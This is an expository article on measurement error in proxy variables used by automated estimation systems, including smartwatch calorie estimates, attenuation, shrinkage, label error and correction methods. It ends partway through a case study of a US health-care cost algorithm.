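# Measurement error from proxy variables in automated estimation systems

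## What proxies are and how estimates built on them go wrong

A proxy variable is a quantity that people measure in place of one they cannot observe, or cannot observe cheaply. Economists use national output per head as a proxy for quality of life, and climate scientists use tree-ring width as a proxy for the climate of past centuries. Automated systems rely on proxies whenever the quantity of interest, such as a patient's need for care or a defendant's future conduct, is missing from the data.

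The calorie count on a smartwatch is an everyday example of an estimate built on proxies. A laboratory measures the energy a person burns by analysing the oxygen they breathe in and the carbon dioxide they breathe out. A watch can measure neither, so the manufacturer's algorithm estimates calories from a light sensor that detects the pulse at the wrist, a motion sensor, and the age, sex, height and weight that the wearer typed in. Hogue, Khoury and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement in wrist worn physical activity trackers*, reviewed 47 studies and found that even recent devices miss the laboratory figure for energy by 10 to 40 per cent, although heart rates and step counts have become much more accurate.

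*Body fat, skin tone, and the accuracy of smartwatch caloric expenditure estimates* (Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues, 2026) compared watches from four brands with a portable breath analyser on 58 adults riding an exercise bike. Over ten minutes of cycling, with a rest before and after, the Apple watch overstated the energy burned by an average of 22 kilocalories, the Samsung by 57 and the Garmin by 69. The Fitbit's average error was 3 kilocalories after the researchers excluded seven implausible readings, and 129 with those readings included. For all four brands, the error grew with the wearer's body fat.

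In this example, energy burned is the target, the quantity that a system's makers want it to estimate, whether or not anyone can observe it. A proxy is an observable quantity used in place of the target. Heart rate is a proxy feature, meaning that the model uses it as an input. A proxy label is a proxy that the model learns to predict. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, list some common proxies and their targets: the cost of care for medical need, re-arrest for reoffending, loan default for creditworthiness, and supervisors' reviews for job performance. The same quantity can be both feature and label, as when a hospital predicts next year's spending on a patient from last year's.

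*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) separates targets that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that someone could measure with enough time and money, such as a patient's health in detail. The watch's target is of the second kind, because its estimates can be checked with a breath analyser.

### Random, systematic and differential error

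Random error is a gap between proxy and target that averages to zero and is unrelated to the target or to the person in question. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate it with a ruler. The ruler tilts a little, the marks are coarse, the hand slips, and so each measurement of a person's height $h$ comes out as

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \varepsilon_n$$

where the errors $\varepsilon_n$ fall on both sides of zero. Take enough measurements and their average settles on the true height.

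If the person wears shoes with soles three centimetres thick, every measurement becomes $h + 3 + \varepsilon_n$. The extra three centimetres are systematic error, which does not average out however much data anyone collects. If a single measurement is typically off by one centimetre at random, the random error in the average shrinks to about a tenth of a centimetre after a hundred measurements and a hundredth after ten thousand, but the three-centimetre error remains. The European Food Safety Authority makes the same distinction in its *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, which states that systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large study. Anyone who knows the size of the error can subtract it, but finding the size takes a measurement from outside the dataset, in this case a barefoot one.

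Drawing on their work on proxy measures at Meta, Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) warn in *proxymate* that a strong correlation between a proxy and its target does not rule out error. For example, a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high correlates perfectly with the temperature.

Differential error is systematic error whose size or direction differs between groups of people. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by larger amounts. Subtracting the average exaggeration from everyone's reported height would still leave the men's heights too high on average and would make the women's too low.

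The watches have the same problem with body fat, probably because developers fitted and checked their formulas on leaner people. This is a guess for the commercial watches, because the manufacturers keep their algorithms secret. *Developing and comparing a new BMI inclusive energy expenditure algorithm* (Wei, Romano and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven existing algorithms for research-grade activity monitors, which their developers had validated mainly in people without obesity. Differential error can also occur without anyone misreporting anything. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of credit records that cover only loans from formal banks. Immigrant communities have historically borrowed more through informal channels, so the records understate how much they have paid back.

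Adding data usually means adding people, not taking more readings of each person. This reduces random error in an average across people, but it does not make a proxy feature less noisy, because each new person's reading is as noisy as everyone else's. Labels that come from human judgement have a similar problem. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, attribute errors in labelling training data to momentary lapses, the stable habits of each labeller, and the difficulty of the item itself. Adding labellers reduces the effect of one person's lapses and habits, but it does not help with an ambiguous item that nearly everyone misreads in the same direction.

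### Why a model's accuracy does not cover the gap

To train a model, developers adjust it until its predictions come close to the labels in a set of past records. To test it, they set some records aside, predict their labels and count how far the predictions miss. If the label is a proxy, the target plays no part in either step. Write $f(X)$ for the prediction from features $X$, $Y$ for the proxy label and $Y^*$ for the target. The model's real error then splits into two pieces:

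$$f(X) - Y^* = \big(f(X) - Y\big) + \big(Y - Y^*\big)$$

Reported accuracy is based on $f(X) - Y$, the difference between the prediction and the label. The measurement error is $Y - Y^*$, the difference between the label and the target, and adding more test records with the same kind of label will not reveal it.

The usual test, which compares a model's predictions with the proxy, can favor a model that reproduces the proxy's errors. Suppose a firm wants to predict job performance and trains a model on supervisors' ratings, but the supervisors rate night staff one point too low because they seldom see them work. A model that predicts scores one point lower for night staff will match the ratings better than one that does not.

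*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a real case at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which wanted to flag fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish, so the department labeled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy, including honest mistakes. High accuracy on this label would show that the model finds inaccurate claims, but showing that it finds fraud would require separate evidence. Guerdan and colleagues complain that research on decision aids often omits such evidence and reports better performance against "ground truth" labels that are only proxies.

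Past decisions can also make the label and target diverge by affecting the outcomes recorded in the data, an effect called decision dependency. In an example from Guerdan and colleagues, enrolling a patient in a treatment programme can raise the patient's medical costs while improving their health, so cost rises as need falls. Sometimes a decision prevents the outcome from occurring. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

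### Jacobs and Wallach's account of measurement

Psychologists, educational testers and political scientists have long had to measure invisible things such as intelligence and ideology, and Jacobs and Wallach bring their methods to computer science. Jacobs and Wallach begin with the construct, an abstraction that nobody observes directly and that corresponds to the target. Operationalisation links the construct to things people can observe, and it always involves assumptions.

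Jacobs and Wallach's simplest example uses income to measure socioeconomic status. This assumes that status equals income and that the recorded income is correct, and either assumption can fail without the other. An artist with a large fortune and a small income has a higher status than their income suggests, even if their payslips are accurate. The second assumption failed in Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, according to a Human Rights Watch report that they cite. The system added up a claimant's wages over a one-month window. If someone was paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same window, and the system would then treat £2,000 as their monthly wage.

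Reliability is the degree to which similar inputs give similar outputs. Jacobs and Wallach focus mainly on test–retest reliability, which means that if the construct has not changed, a second measurement should agree with the first. They cite a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a "value-added" model, which rates teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. The developers of Universal Credit could have tested this kind of reliability by checking whether a claimant's income came out the same whichever day the window opened. A reliable measurement can still be wrong, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms heavy.

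Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the target and not something else. Jacobs and Wallach argue that it is a matter of degree, not a yes-or-no property, and divide it into seven aspects. Two of these, convergent and discriminant validity, need more explanation than the other five.

- Face validity: do the measurements look plausible? Income places a chief executive above a barista, as one would expect.
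- Content validity: does the measure take in everything that belongs to the construct, and nothing that does not? Income leaves out wealth, education and occupation.
- Predictive validity: do the measurements predict other things that ought to go with the construct but were not part of the measure? Height should predict weight to some extent.
- Hypothesis validity: do the measurements support interesting hypotheses about the construct? People of lower status tend to have worse health, and income would mostly show this, with exceptions such as students from rich families.
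- Consequential validity: what happens when people act on the measurements? A kitchen counter built to suit someone's standing height is out of reach if they use a wheelchair.

Consequential validity differs from the others in that the height in that example may be correct. It is included because acting on a measure can change what the measure captures. Schools whose funding or staffing depended on value-added scores began to manipulate the scores and teach to the test. This is an example of optimisation, which means selecting, training or acting so as to raise a proxy's value. The tendency of proxies to fail under optimisation is usually called Goodhart's law.

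A measure has convergent validity when it agrees with other measures of the same construct that are already known to be valid. The smartwatch study tests for this, with breath analysis as the established measure. Disagreement is harder to interpret when neither measure is known to be valid. Jacobs and Wallach mention another teacher, Sarah Wysocki, who got a low value-added score but excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents. At least one of the two must be off, but a reader who suspects the score still needs a reason to trust the reviews. Agreement can also mislead. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to judge a defendant's risk of reoffending, counts reoffending as a new arrest within two years. It would probably agree well with other scores built on arrests, but that would be weak evidence that it is valid, because all of these scores share the flaws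 of arrests as a record of crime.

Discriminant validity concerns whether a measure has picked up some other construct. Measurements of two constructs should correlate only as much as the constructs themselves are related. In the United States, socioeconomic status is somewhat related to gender and closely related to race, so a measure of status would be suspect if it correlated perfectly with gender or not at all with race.

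Coston gives the example of a depression questionnaire that actually measures anxiety. Because the two conditions often occur together, the questionnaire could pass for a good measure of depression, and patients might get the wrong treatment. The classic check in psychology is to measure both conditions with both a questionnaire and an interview. The two depression scores should agree more closely than the questionnaire's depression and anxiety scores do. If they don't, the questionnaire scores may reflect how people fill in questionnaires. Most prediction models lack a second set of measurements, so Coston proposes checking instead whether the model predicts its intended outcomes with less error than an outcome it should not predict, such as an applicant's race.

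### Calibration

A score is calibrated when it matches the average outcome among the people who receive it. If 30 of every 100 people with a score of 30 per cent go on to be re-arrested, the score is calibrated on re-arrest. Calibration is different from ranking people in the right order. Halving a set of calibrated scores would leave the order unchanged but make every score too low.

Any claim that a score is calibrated has to name the outcome, because calibration on a proxy does not carry over to the target. Suppose police in two districts arrest only people who have reoffended, but catch half of them in the first district and three-quarters in the second. If 30 of every 100 people with a score of 30 per cent are re-arrested in each district, the score is perfectly calibrated on arrests in both, but 60 of those 100 people have reoffended in the first district and 40 in the second. Similarly,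 Liu and colleagues recount that an American health-care algorithm looked well calibrated across racial groups on costs but was not well calibrated on health needs.

### Two senses of "bias"

In statistics, bias is systematic error, and the term implies no blame. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines it as an estimate of a systematic measurement error. In ordinary speech, the word is an accusation. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic bias in autonomous systems*, trace much of the confusion about biased algorithms to this double use. They treat bias as any deviation from a standard and ask whether the speaker means a statistical, moral or legal one. In the figures they used, women made up 7.8 per cent of American aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both shares differ from women's share of the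 population, but whether either is a moral wrong depends on a moral standard and on how the gap arose.

Mitchell and colleagues imagine a perfect measurement of crime. The data would have no statistical bias, but they could still reflect unjust social conditions, including decisions about what counts as a crime. Arrest data can have both problems. Where racist policing leads to more arrests of one group for the same conduct, the data contain a differential error and also reflect an injustice.

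*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) objects to the statistical sense because a definition based on distance from the truth leaves out both the harm that errors do and the social conditions that produce them. That is true, but it seems a reason to give the harm its own name, and two names for it already exist.

Discrimination can be direct, which means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, or indirect, which means having an unjustified rule or practice that puts their group at a disadvantage. People disagree about exactly what counts as discrimination. Prejudice is hostility towards a group, or a belief about it held despite evidence against it.

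## The statistics of error in a proxy

The simplest model of measurement error treats a reading as the truth plus noise. Suppose a hospital uses a questionnaire to measure how much care its patients need. If $X^*$ is a patient's true need and $X$ is their score, then

$$X = X^* + \varepsilon$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero and is unrelated to need. Statisticians call this classical error. Some patients misread a question or fill in the form on a bad day, and because each of them answers only once, their errors have no chance to average out.

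How much the noise matters depends on how much the patients differ from one another. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures both kinds of spread, and because the noise is unrelated to need, the two variances add. If true need has a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, the scores have a variance of 5. The reliability ratio is the share of the variance in the readings that comes from real differences between people:

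$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(X^*) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)} = \frac{4}{4+1} = 0.8$$

Psychologists define the reliability of a test in the same way, as Chew and colleagues note. The hospital can estimate the ratio without observing anyone's true need by giving patients the questionnaire twice. If the noise is independent each time, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals $\lambda$, although this check does not detect systematic error. The ratio depends on who fills in the questionnaire. On a ward where patients are about equally ill, with a variance of 1 in true need, the same questionnaire would have a reliability of only 0.5.

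### How noise in an input flattens a slope

Suppose that each extra point of need adds £100 to the yearly cost of a patient's care, and that an analyst tries to recover this figure from scores and costs. Least squares, the usual method of fitting a line, divides the covariance of score and cost (a measure of how far they rise and fall together) by the variance of the score. If $\beta$ is the true slope and $Y$ the cost, the fitted slope in a large sample is

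$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{\beta \, \mathrm{Var}(X^*)}{\mathrm{Var}(X^*) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)} = \lambda\beta$$

The noise is unrelated to costs, so it adds nothing to the numerator of the fraction, but it adds its whole variance to the denominator. With a reliability of 0.8, the analyst finds £80 instead of £100. Statisticians call this flattening attenuation. According to *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026), the same formula holds when the noisy input is another model's prediction, provided the prediction's errors are classical.

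Collecting more records does not reduce the flattening, because $\lambda$ does not depend on the number of records. According to *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2025), noise with a tenth of the spread of the true values flattens the slope by 1 per cent, noise with a third of the spread by 10 per cent, and noise with the same spread by half.

Ting, an astronomer, also tested whether a more flexible model would avoid this flattening. He trained a neural network with over 4,000 parameters on 1,000 noisy readings, where the rule to learn was $y = 2x$. Its predictions flattened by the same factor as those of a straight line. The slope fell to about 0.9 of the correct value when the real spread was three times the noise, and to about 0.1 when it was 0.3 times the noise. Penalising large weights, which developers do to stop a model from fitting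 quirks of its training data, made no difference. For curved relationships, the simulations in Ting's earlier paper, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024), showed more flattening than his approximate formula predicts when the noise exceeds the real spread.

Ting calls attenuation a bias, which it is for someone who wants to know what a point of need costs. But £80 is the right figure for someone who only wants to predict costs from the questionnaire, because a patient who scores one point higher than another has on average only 0.8 points more need. It stops being the right figure when the use changes, for example if the hospital brings in a more accurate questionnaire and keeps the old formula.

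When a model has several inputs, noise in one of them changes the weights on the others. Suppose the analyst adds each patient's age. Age may have no effect on costs beyond its link with need, but the model will still give it some weight, because age helps to make up for what the noisy score misses. (*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) contrasts this kind of noise with the misclassification of people's race in audits.)

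### The best estimate for one person

Suppose an older patient scores 10, and that need among older patients follows a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a variance of 4. A patient whose true need is 9 scores 10 if the noise is +1, and a patient whose true need is 11 scores 10 if the noise is −1. The two amounts of noise are equally likely, but about twelve times as many older patients have a need near 9 as near 11. So most of the people who score 10 need less care than their score suggests. The best estimate is a weighted average of the person's own reading and the mean $\mu$ of their group:

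$$\hat{X}^* = \lambda X + (1-\lambda)\mu = 0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 5 = 9$$

If younger patients have a mean need of 3, with the same variance and the same noise, the best estimate for a younger patient who scores 10 is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 3 = 8.6$. The questionnaire works equally well for both groups, but a need of 10 is rarer among younger patients, so their score of 10 is more likely to be too high by chance. *Regression To The Mean Fallacies* credits Truman Kelley, an American psychologist who published on the subject from 1923, as one of the first to point out what this means for test scores.

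Now suppose the hospital ignores age. If it has equal numbers of older and younger patients and fits one line to all of them, the line is roughly

$$\hat{X}^* = 0.67 + 0.83X$$

which gives 9 for anyone who scores 10. That is right on average for the older patients and 0.4 too high for the younger ones. Across all scores, the line puts younger patients 0.17 points too high on average and older patients 0.17 too low. Nobody at the hospital is prejudiced, and the noise is the same for everyone. The random error in the questionnaire has become a differential error in the estimates, because the hospital pulls everyone's score towards a single average when the two groups have different ones.

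Overestimating someone's need may get them unnecessary care, but overestimating their risk of crime may get them locked up. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that risk scores that ignore gender can overestimate the risk for women, because women are usually less likely to go on to commit violence than men whose records look the same. Some places, including Wisconsin, therefore use separate tools for men and women. The gap between men and women with matching records could come from noise in the records or from a real difference between men and women who have done the same things, and an analyst cannot tell which from the scores alone.

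If the hospital uses age, its estimates become more accurate, but two patients who gave the same answers now get different estimates because one is older. Economists call this statistical discrimination. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) recounts Aigner and Cain's classic 1977 result that when readings are unbiased but noisy, a rational decision-maker has an incentive to weigh group membership alongside them. If the group is protected and the lower estimate brings worse treatment, using group membership to correct the error can be direct discrimination.

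A less noisy measurement eases the dilemma. If patients filled in the questionnaire four times, with independent noise each time, the variance of the noise in their average score would fall from 1 to 0.25. The estimates for an average score of 10 would then be 9.71 and 9.59, and the gap between older and younger patients' estimates would shrink from 0.4 to 0.12. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* makes a similar point about lending, where more informative scores would cluster less around the group averages.

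The amount of noise can also differ between groups. *Degrees of Devaluation* (2026), which models graduate pay in India, assumes that employers pay each graduate their expected ability and have noisier information about graduates from a disadvantaged group. Those graduates' pay then depends more on the group's average and less on their own ability. Suppose ability has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4 in both groups, and the noise has a variance of 1 in one group and 4 in the other. A reading of 10 leads to an estimate of 9 in the group with less noise and 7.5 in the group with more, so the strongest members of the noisier group lose. A reading of 0 leads to estimates of 1 and 2.5, so its weakest members gain.

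### Why predictions bunch around the average

When older patients are grouped by true need instead of by score, the formula's estimates are on average too low for those with high need and too high for those with low need. Patients with a true need of 9 score 9 on average, so their average estimate is $0.8 \times 9 + 0.2 \times 5 = 8.2$. Those with a true need of 1 get an average estimate of 1.8.

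The estimates understate need among the patients who need the most, which is consistent with the claim that they are the best available. They are still calibrated on the target, because among older patients with an *estimate* of 9, the average need is exactly 9.

Any model that works from incomplete information and minimises squared error will pull its predictions toward the average, even when its inputs are not noisy. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, imagine a satellite image of a place that looks as if it should score 80 on a wealth index. If the training data contain one such place and thousands that scored around 70, the model will predict something closer to 70.

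They also measured the effect in data on about 69,000 clusters of households in 30 African countries, surveyed between 2009 and 2020 and scored for wealth from 0 to 100. They trained a model to predict the scores from satellite images and tested it on places left out of the training data. The model explained about 75 per cent of the variance, but the slope of its predictions against surveyed wealth was 0.79, so two places that were 10 points apart in the surveys were about 8 points apart in the predictions, on average. It overestimated the wealth of poor places and underestimated that of rich ones.

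One should expect a slope like this from a good model. When predictions are calibrated on the target, the slope equals the share of variance that the model explains, so 75 per cent implies a slope of about 0.75, and only a perfect model would reach 1. Pettersson and colleagues also tried a training method that penalises errors in the average for each fifth of the wealth distribution. This reduced the shrinkage, raising the slope to 0.99, but it made predictions for individual places less accurate, and the variance explained fell to between 67 and 70 per cent.

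Shrinkage matters most when someone uses the predictions to compare groups. If an aid programme raised wealth by 5 points, a comparison based on these predictions would show a gain of about 4.

Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, looked for the same pattern in ten countries. Their maps underestimated wealth in cities and overestimated it in the countryside, as expected from shrinkage, since cities were richer on average in all ten. To test whether noise alone could explain how the maps ranked places, they added random noise to the surveyed wealth until it was as inaccurate as the maps. The noisy figures generally ranked rural areas as too rich. The maps did the same in most countries, though their error was usually smaller than that of the noisy figures.

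In the United States and the Philippines, however, the maps ranked rural areas as too poor. Aiken and colleagues suggest that the models rely heavily on recognising built-up land and so miss poor people in cities. When they simulated an aid programme for the poorest fifth of areas, the maps gave rural areas 2 to 3 percentage points too much in these two countries and 1 to 5 points too little in the other eight. So shrinkage explains a good part of the errors in these maps, but an analyst who assumed it explained all of them would get the direction of the error wrong in two of the ten countries.

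### Error in the label

Noise does less damage in a label than in an input. Let the label be $Y = Y^* + e$, where $Y^*$ is the target and the noise $e$ averages zero and is unrelated to the features $X$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[Y^* \mid X] + \mathbb{E}[e \mid X] = \mathbb{E}[Y^* \mid X]$$

so the average label among people with given features equals their average target. A model that learns to predict the average label has learnt the right thing. The cost is precision. If the noise doubles the variance that the features cannot explain, the analyst needs about twice as many records for the same precision, but here, unlike with attenuation, more records do solve the problem. The model will also look worse in testing than it is, because its predictions miss the noise in the test labels.

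This works only if the noise is independent and additive, and many labels do not meet that condition. Some are estimates from another model, which have already shrunk towards an average. *Beyond the Null Effect* (2026), which analyses teaching quality in an American programme for very young children, leaves its outcomes unshrunk for this reason. In the hospital example, a treatment that cut older patients' need by 2 points would lower their questionnaire scores by 2 on average, but the shrunken estimates by only 1.6.

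Yes-or-no labels cannot have classical error, because the label for a true "yes" can be wrong in only one direction. Suppose labellers get 10 per cent of cases wrong at random, whatever the truth. If 5 per cent of patients have a disease, the labellers will mark 14 per cent as having it: 4.5 per cent correctly and 9.5 per cent by mistake. If 90 per cent have it, they will mark 82 per cent. Although the labellers favour neither answer, their mistakes pull every rate towards 50 per cent and make the rare disease look almost three times as common as it is.

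Differential error does more harm, even when the data contain no noise. Suppose a health programme uses spending on care as a proxy for need, converts it to the same scale as need, and admits patients who score 7 or more. City and rural patients all have a need of 8. The proxy score is 8 for city patients but only 6 for rural patients, because they live far from the hospital and make fewer visits. A model that predicts the proxy perfectly will underestimate each rural patient's need by 2 points, so the programme will admit every city patient and turn away every rural one.

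This is bound to happen, because a model that predicts the label perfectly reproduces the label's error. A cruder model can estimate need more accurately. With equal numbers of city and rural patients, a model that gave everyone the average label of 7 would be off by one point from every patient's label and from every patient's need. Its mean squared error on need would be 1, compared with 2 for the model that predicts the label perfectly, and it would admit everybody.

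The example also shows why a repair for noisy features can backfire. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a white and a black defendant who have sold drugs equally often, where the police have arrested the black defendant more. A model that counts past arrests will rate him the higher risk. If the labels are accurate, telling the model each defendant's race solves this, because it can learn that a drug arrest means less for black defendants. But if the labels have a differential error of their own, the same step teaches the model that error. The crude model that gave every patient a 7 did so because it could not tell city from rural patients. Once it knows where they live, it will predict 8 and 6. (There is also a theorem on when leaving out features brings a model closer to its target.)

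Corbett-Davies and Goel consider errors in labels perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. That seems right, because a model can learn to compensate for a bad feature by comparing it with the label, but has nothing to check the label itself against.

### Correcting with a sample of true measurements

If analysts can measure the target for some people, they can learn how it relates to the proxy and apply that relationship to everyone else. Nutrition researchers, for example, give everyone in a study a cheap questionnaire about their diet and have a smaller group also keep detailed food records. They then use regression calibration, which replaces each questionnaire answer with the best estimate of the true value. In the hospital example, this method replaces an older patient's score of 10 with 9. An analyst who fits costs to the replaced scores gets a slope of £100 again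 instead of £80.

Estimates that still contain errors can give the right slope if the errors are Berkson errors, in which the true values scatter around the reading, rather than classical errors, in which readings scatter around the true value. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* gives the example of researchers who lacked readings of radon, a radioactive gas, for some people and used the average for their area instead. This kind of error does not flatten the slope if the averages are exact and people's exposure varies by the same amount within each area.

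*Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* lists the assumptions behind regression calibration in nutrition research. The questionnaire and the food records used to calibrate it must have a linear relationship with similar scatter throughout, and the analyst must include every other variable that matters. The food records are also imperfect, so the review recommends testing how much the results depend on them.

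A correction learnt in one population may not hold in another. If the hospital measured true need only in older patients, it would learn that a score of 10 means a need of 9, and would then overestimate younger patients' need by 0.4. *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction* (2026) studies this problem when the true measurements come from an outside study. The correction still holds in the new population if the error is purely Berkson, but it may not if the error is classical, because the best estimate then depends on the average and spread of the true values in each population.

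Analysts who want to compare averages can reverse the shrinkage instead. Pettersson and colleagues used places with survey data to fit a line that predicts the model's output $\hat{Y}$ from true wealth $Y^*$, with slope $k$ and intercept $m$, and then converted every prediction to $(\hat{Y} - m)/k$. In simulations, the slope of estimated treatment effects against true effects was 0.54 before the correction and 1.01 after it. The method assumes that the relationship is linear and that the remaining errors are unrelated to the treatment. It also makes estimates for individuals worse, even though it improves estimates of a treatment's effect on a group. For the older patients, it would turn the estimate of 9, which is the better guess about one patient, back into the raw score of 10.

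Aiken and colleagues tried a simpler correction, shifting the predictions for urban and rural areas so that the average for each matched the surveys. This often brought the allocation of aid closer to what the surveys implied. But it always moved aid towards rural areas, which was the wrong direction in the United States and the Philippines. When they inferred from the images which areas were urban, the correction made no significant difference in most countries.

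Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes no assumption about the form of the model's errors. To estimate an average, the analyst takes the mean prediction for a large number $N$ of people and subtracts the mean error among $n$ other people whose true values are known:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(X_j) - Y^*_j\big)$$

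In the example of the city and rural patients, the mean prediction is 7. If the programme assesses the true need of 200 randomly chosen patients, half of them rural, it will find that the predictions are 1 point too low on average, so the corrected average is $7 - (-1) = 8$.

Combining the 200 assessments with the predictions gives a more precise estimate of the average than the assessments alone. Suppose that true need has a variance of 4 across patients, while the gap between prediction and truth has a variance of 1. The assessments alone would give a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) of 0.14. Adding the predictions for many thousands of other patients reduces it to about 0.07, which would otherwise take 800 assessments.

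The method needs accurate assessments of a random sample. Design-based supervised learning, a related method, lets analysts check some kinds of people more often than others, as long as they know each person's chance of selection. If a hospital assessed only the patients whom doctors already worried about, neither method would be reliable. The correction applies to the average, not to individuals, so the model still gives each rural patient a 6. The programme could calculate separate corrections for city and rural patients, but it would need enough assessments from each group.

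True measurements are often hard to obtain. Pettersson and colleagues note that household surveys across Africa cost millions of dollars and that cuts to American aid have made new ones unlikely. In other cases nobody can observe the target, or past decisions have already changed the outcome that analysts want to measure.

### Correcting with three or more imperfect measures

When nobody has the truth, several flawed measures can sometimes take its place. Suppose three labellers, A, B and C, sort the same texts into "yes" and "no". They make mistakes independently, and each is as accurate on true yeses as on true noes. A and B agree on 82 per cent of the texts, and each of them agrees with C on 74 per cent. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if $p_{AB}$ is the share of texts on which A and B agree, and $a_A$ and $a_B$ are their accuracies,

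$$2p_{AB} - 1 = (2a_A - 1)(2a_B - 1)$$

and likewise for the other two pairs. The left-hand sides are 0.64, 0.48 and 0.48. Assuming that the labellers do better than chance, the only solution is that A and B are right 90 per cent of the time and C is right 80 per cent of the time. Nobody has had to check a single text. With only two labellers there would be one equation and two unknowns.

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, develop this idea for researchers who use language models to label texts. They allow each labeller to have different error rates on yeses and noes. Three labels can form eight patterns, whose shares must add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the share of true yeses and two error rates for each labeller. Once the error rates are known, correcting an average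 is simple. In the disease example, where labellers marked 14 per cent of patients as ill, the analyst subtracts the rate of false alarms and divides by the difference between the rates of correct and false alarms:

$$\frac{0.14 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.05$$

which is the true rate. Egami and Shin combine the labels in a more elaborate way, so that small mistakes in the estimated error rates do little harm.

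The equations assume that A, B and C make their mistakes independently. If all three copied the same faulty source, they would agree on every text, and the equations would give each an estimated accuracy of 100 per cent. Language models may well make the same mistakes, since their training data overlap. Egami and Shin therefore require mistakes to be independent only among texts that share certain recorded features, such as length or difficulty. They also recommend using models from different families, or adding human labellers who cannot see the models' answers.

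The first test of the method estimated how the tone of political advertisements differed between Facebook and television, using simulated labels with independent errors for 12,973 advertisements. When a majority vote of the three best labels was treated as the truth, the 95 per cent confidence intervals, which should contain the right answer 95 times in 100, contained it less than 2 per cent of the time. Even with fifteen labels, a majority vote raised this to only 54 per cent. The new method reached about 95 per cent with three labels.

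The second test used real labels from GPT-4, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 for 1,412 online complaints in China. It examined whether complaints that accused city-level officials of wrongdoing were less likely to be reported to their superiors. With expert labels for every complaint, the estimated effect was −1.04. Estimates based on a single model's labels ranged from −1.87 to −0.39. The new method gave −0.84 without any expert labels, and design-based supervised learning gave −1.28 with 500 of them. When Egami and Shin resampled the data, the new method's intervals contained the expert result 86 per cent of the time. The figure was 98 per cent for design-based supervised learning and at most 57 per cent for any single model.

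The method corrected much of the distortion caused by the errors, but its intervals were too narrow. Shared mistakes are a likely reason, since two of the three models came from the same family, which Egami and Shin advise against.

A fourth label lets the analyst look for shared mistakes. Four labels give fifteen independent numbers for nine unknowns, so the analyst can check whether one set of error rates fits all fifteen, or whether different trios of labels give the same answer. A mismatch suggests that some labels share mistakes. Passing the check is only weak evidence that they don't, because all four may share the same mistake. Arrests, charges and convictions, for example, all miss a person whom the police never caught.

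## Studies that check an estimate against the thing itself

When researchers can measure the target directly, they collect both the estimate and the direct measurement for the same people and compare the two, group by group. This check is simpler than combining several flawed measures.

Researchers can compare people with the same estimate to see whether the target differs between groups, or compare people with the same true value to see whether the estimates differ. The two comparisons can give different results. In the hospital example, older and younger patients with the same true need got the same average score, but among those who scored 10, the older ones needed more care. A difference in the target between groups with equal scores therefore shows that the score misleads people who rely on it, but finding the cause takes more evidence.

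### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because places are expensive, hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one of the most widely used products at a large academic hospital. They had the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, which outsiders rarely see, along with the patients' medical records.

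The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the current year from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital used this prediction as a score for medical need. It automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

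Black patients were a good deal sicker than white patients, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2. Average rank and cost did not reveal a problem, because Black patients ranked slightly higher (at the 52nd percentile, against the 50th) and cost more ($8,442 a year, against $7,540).

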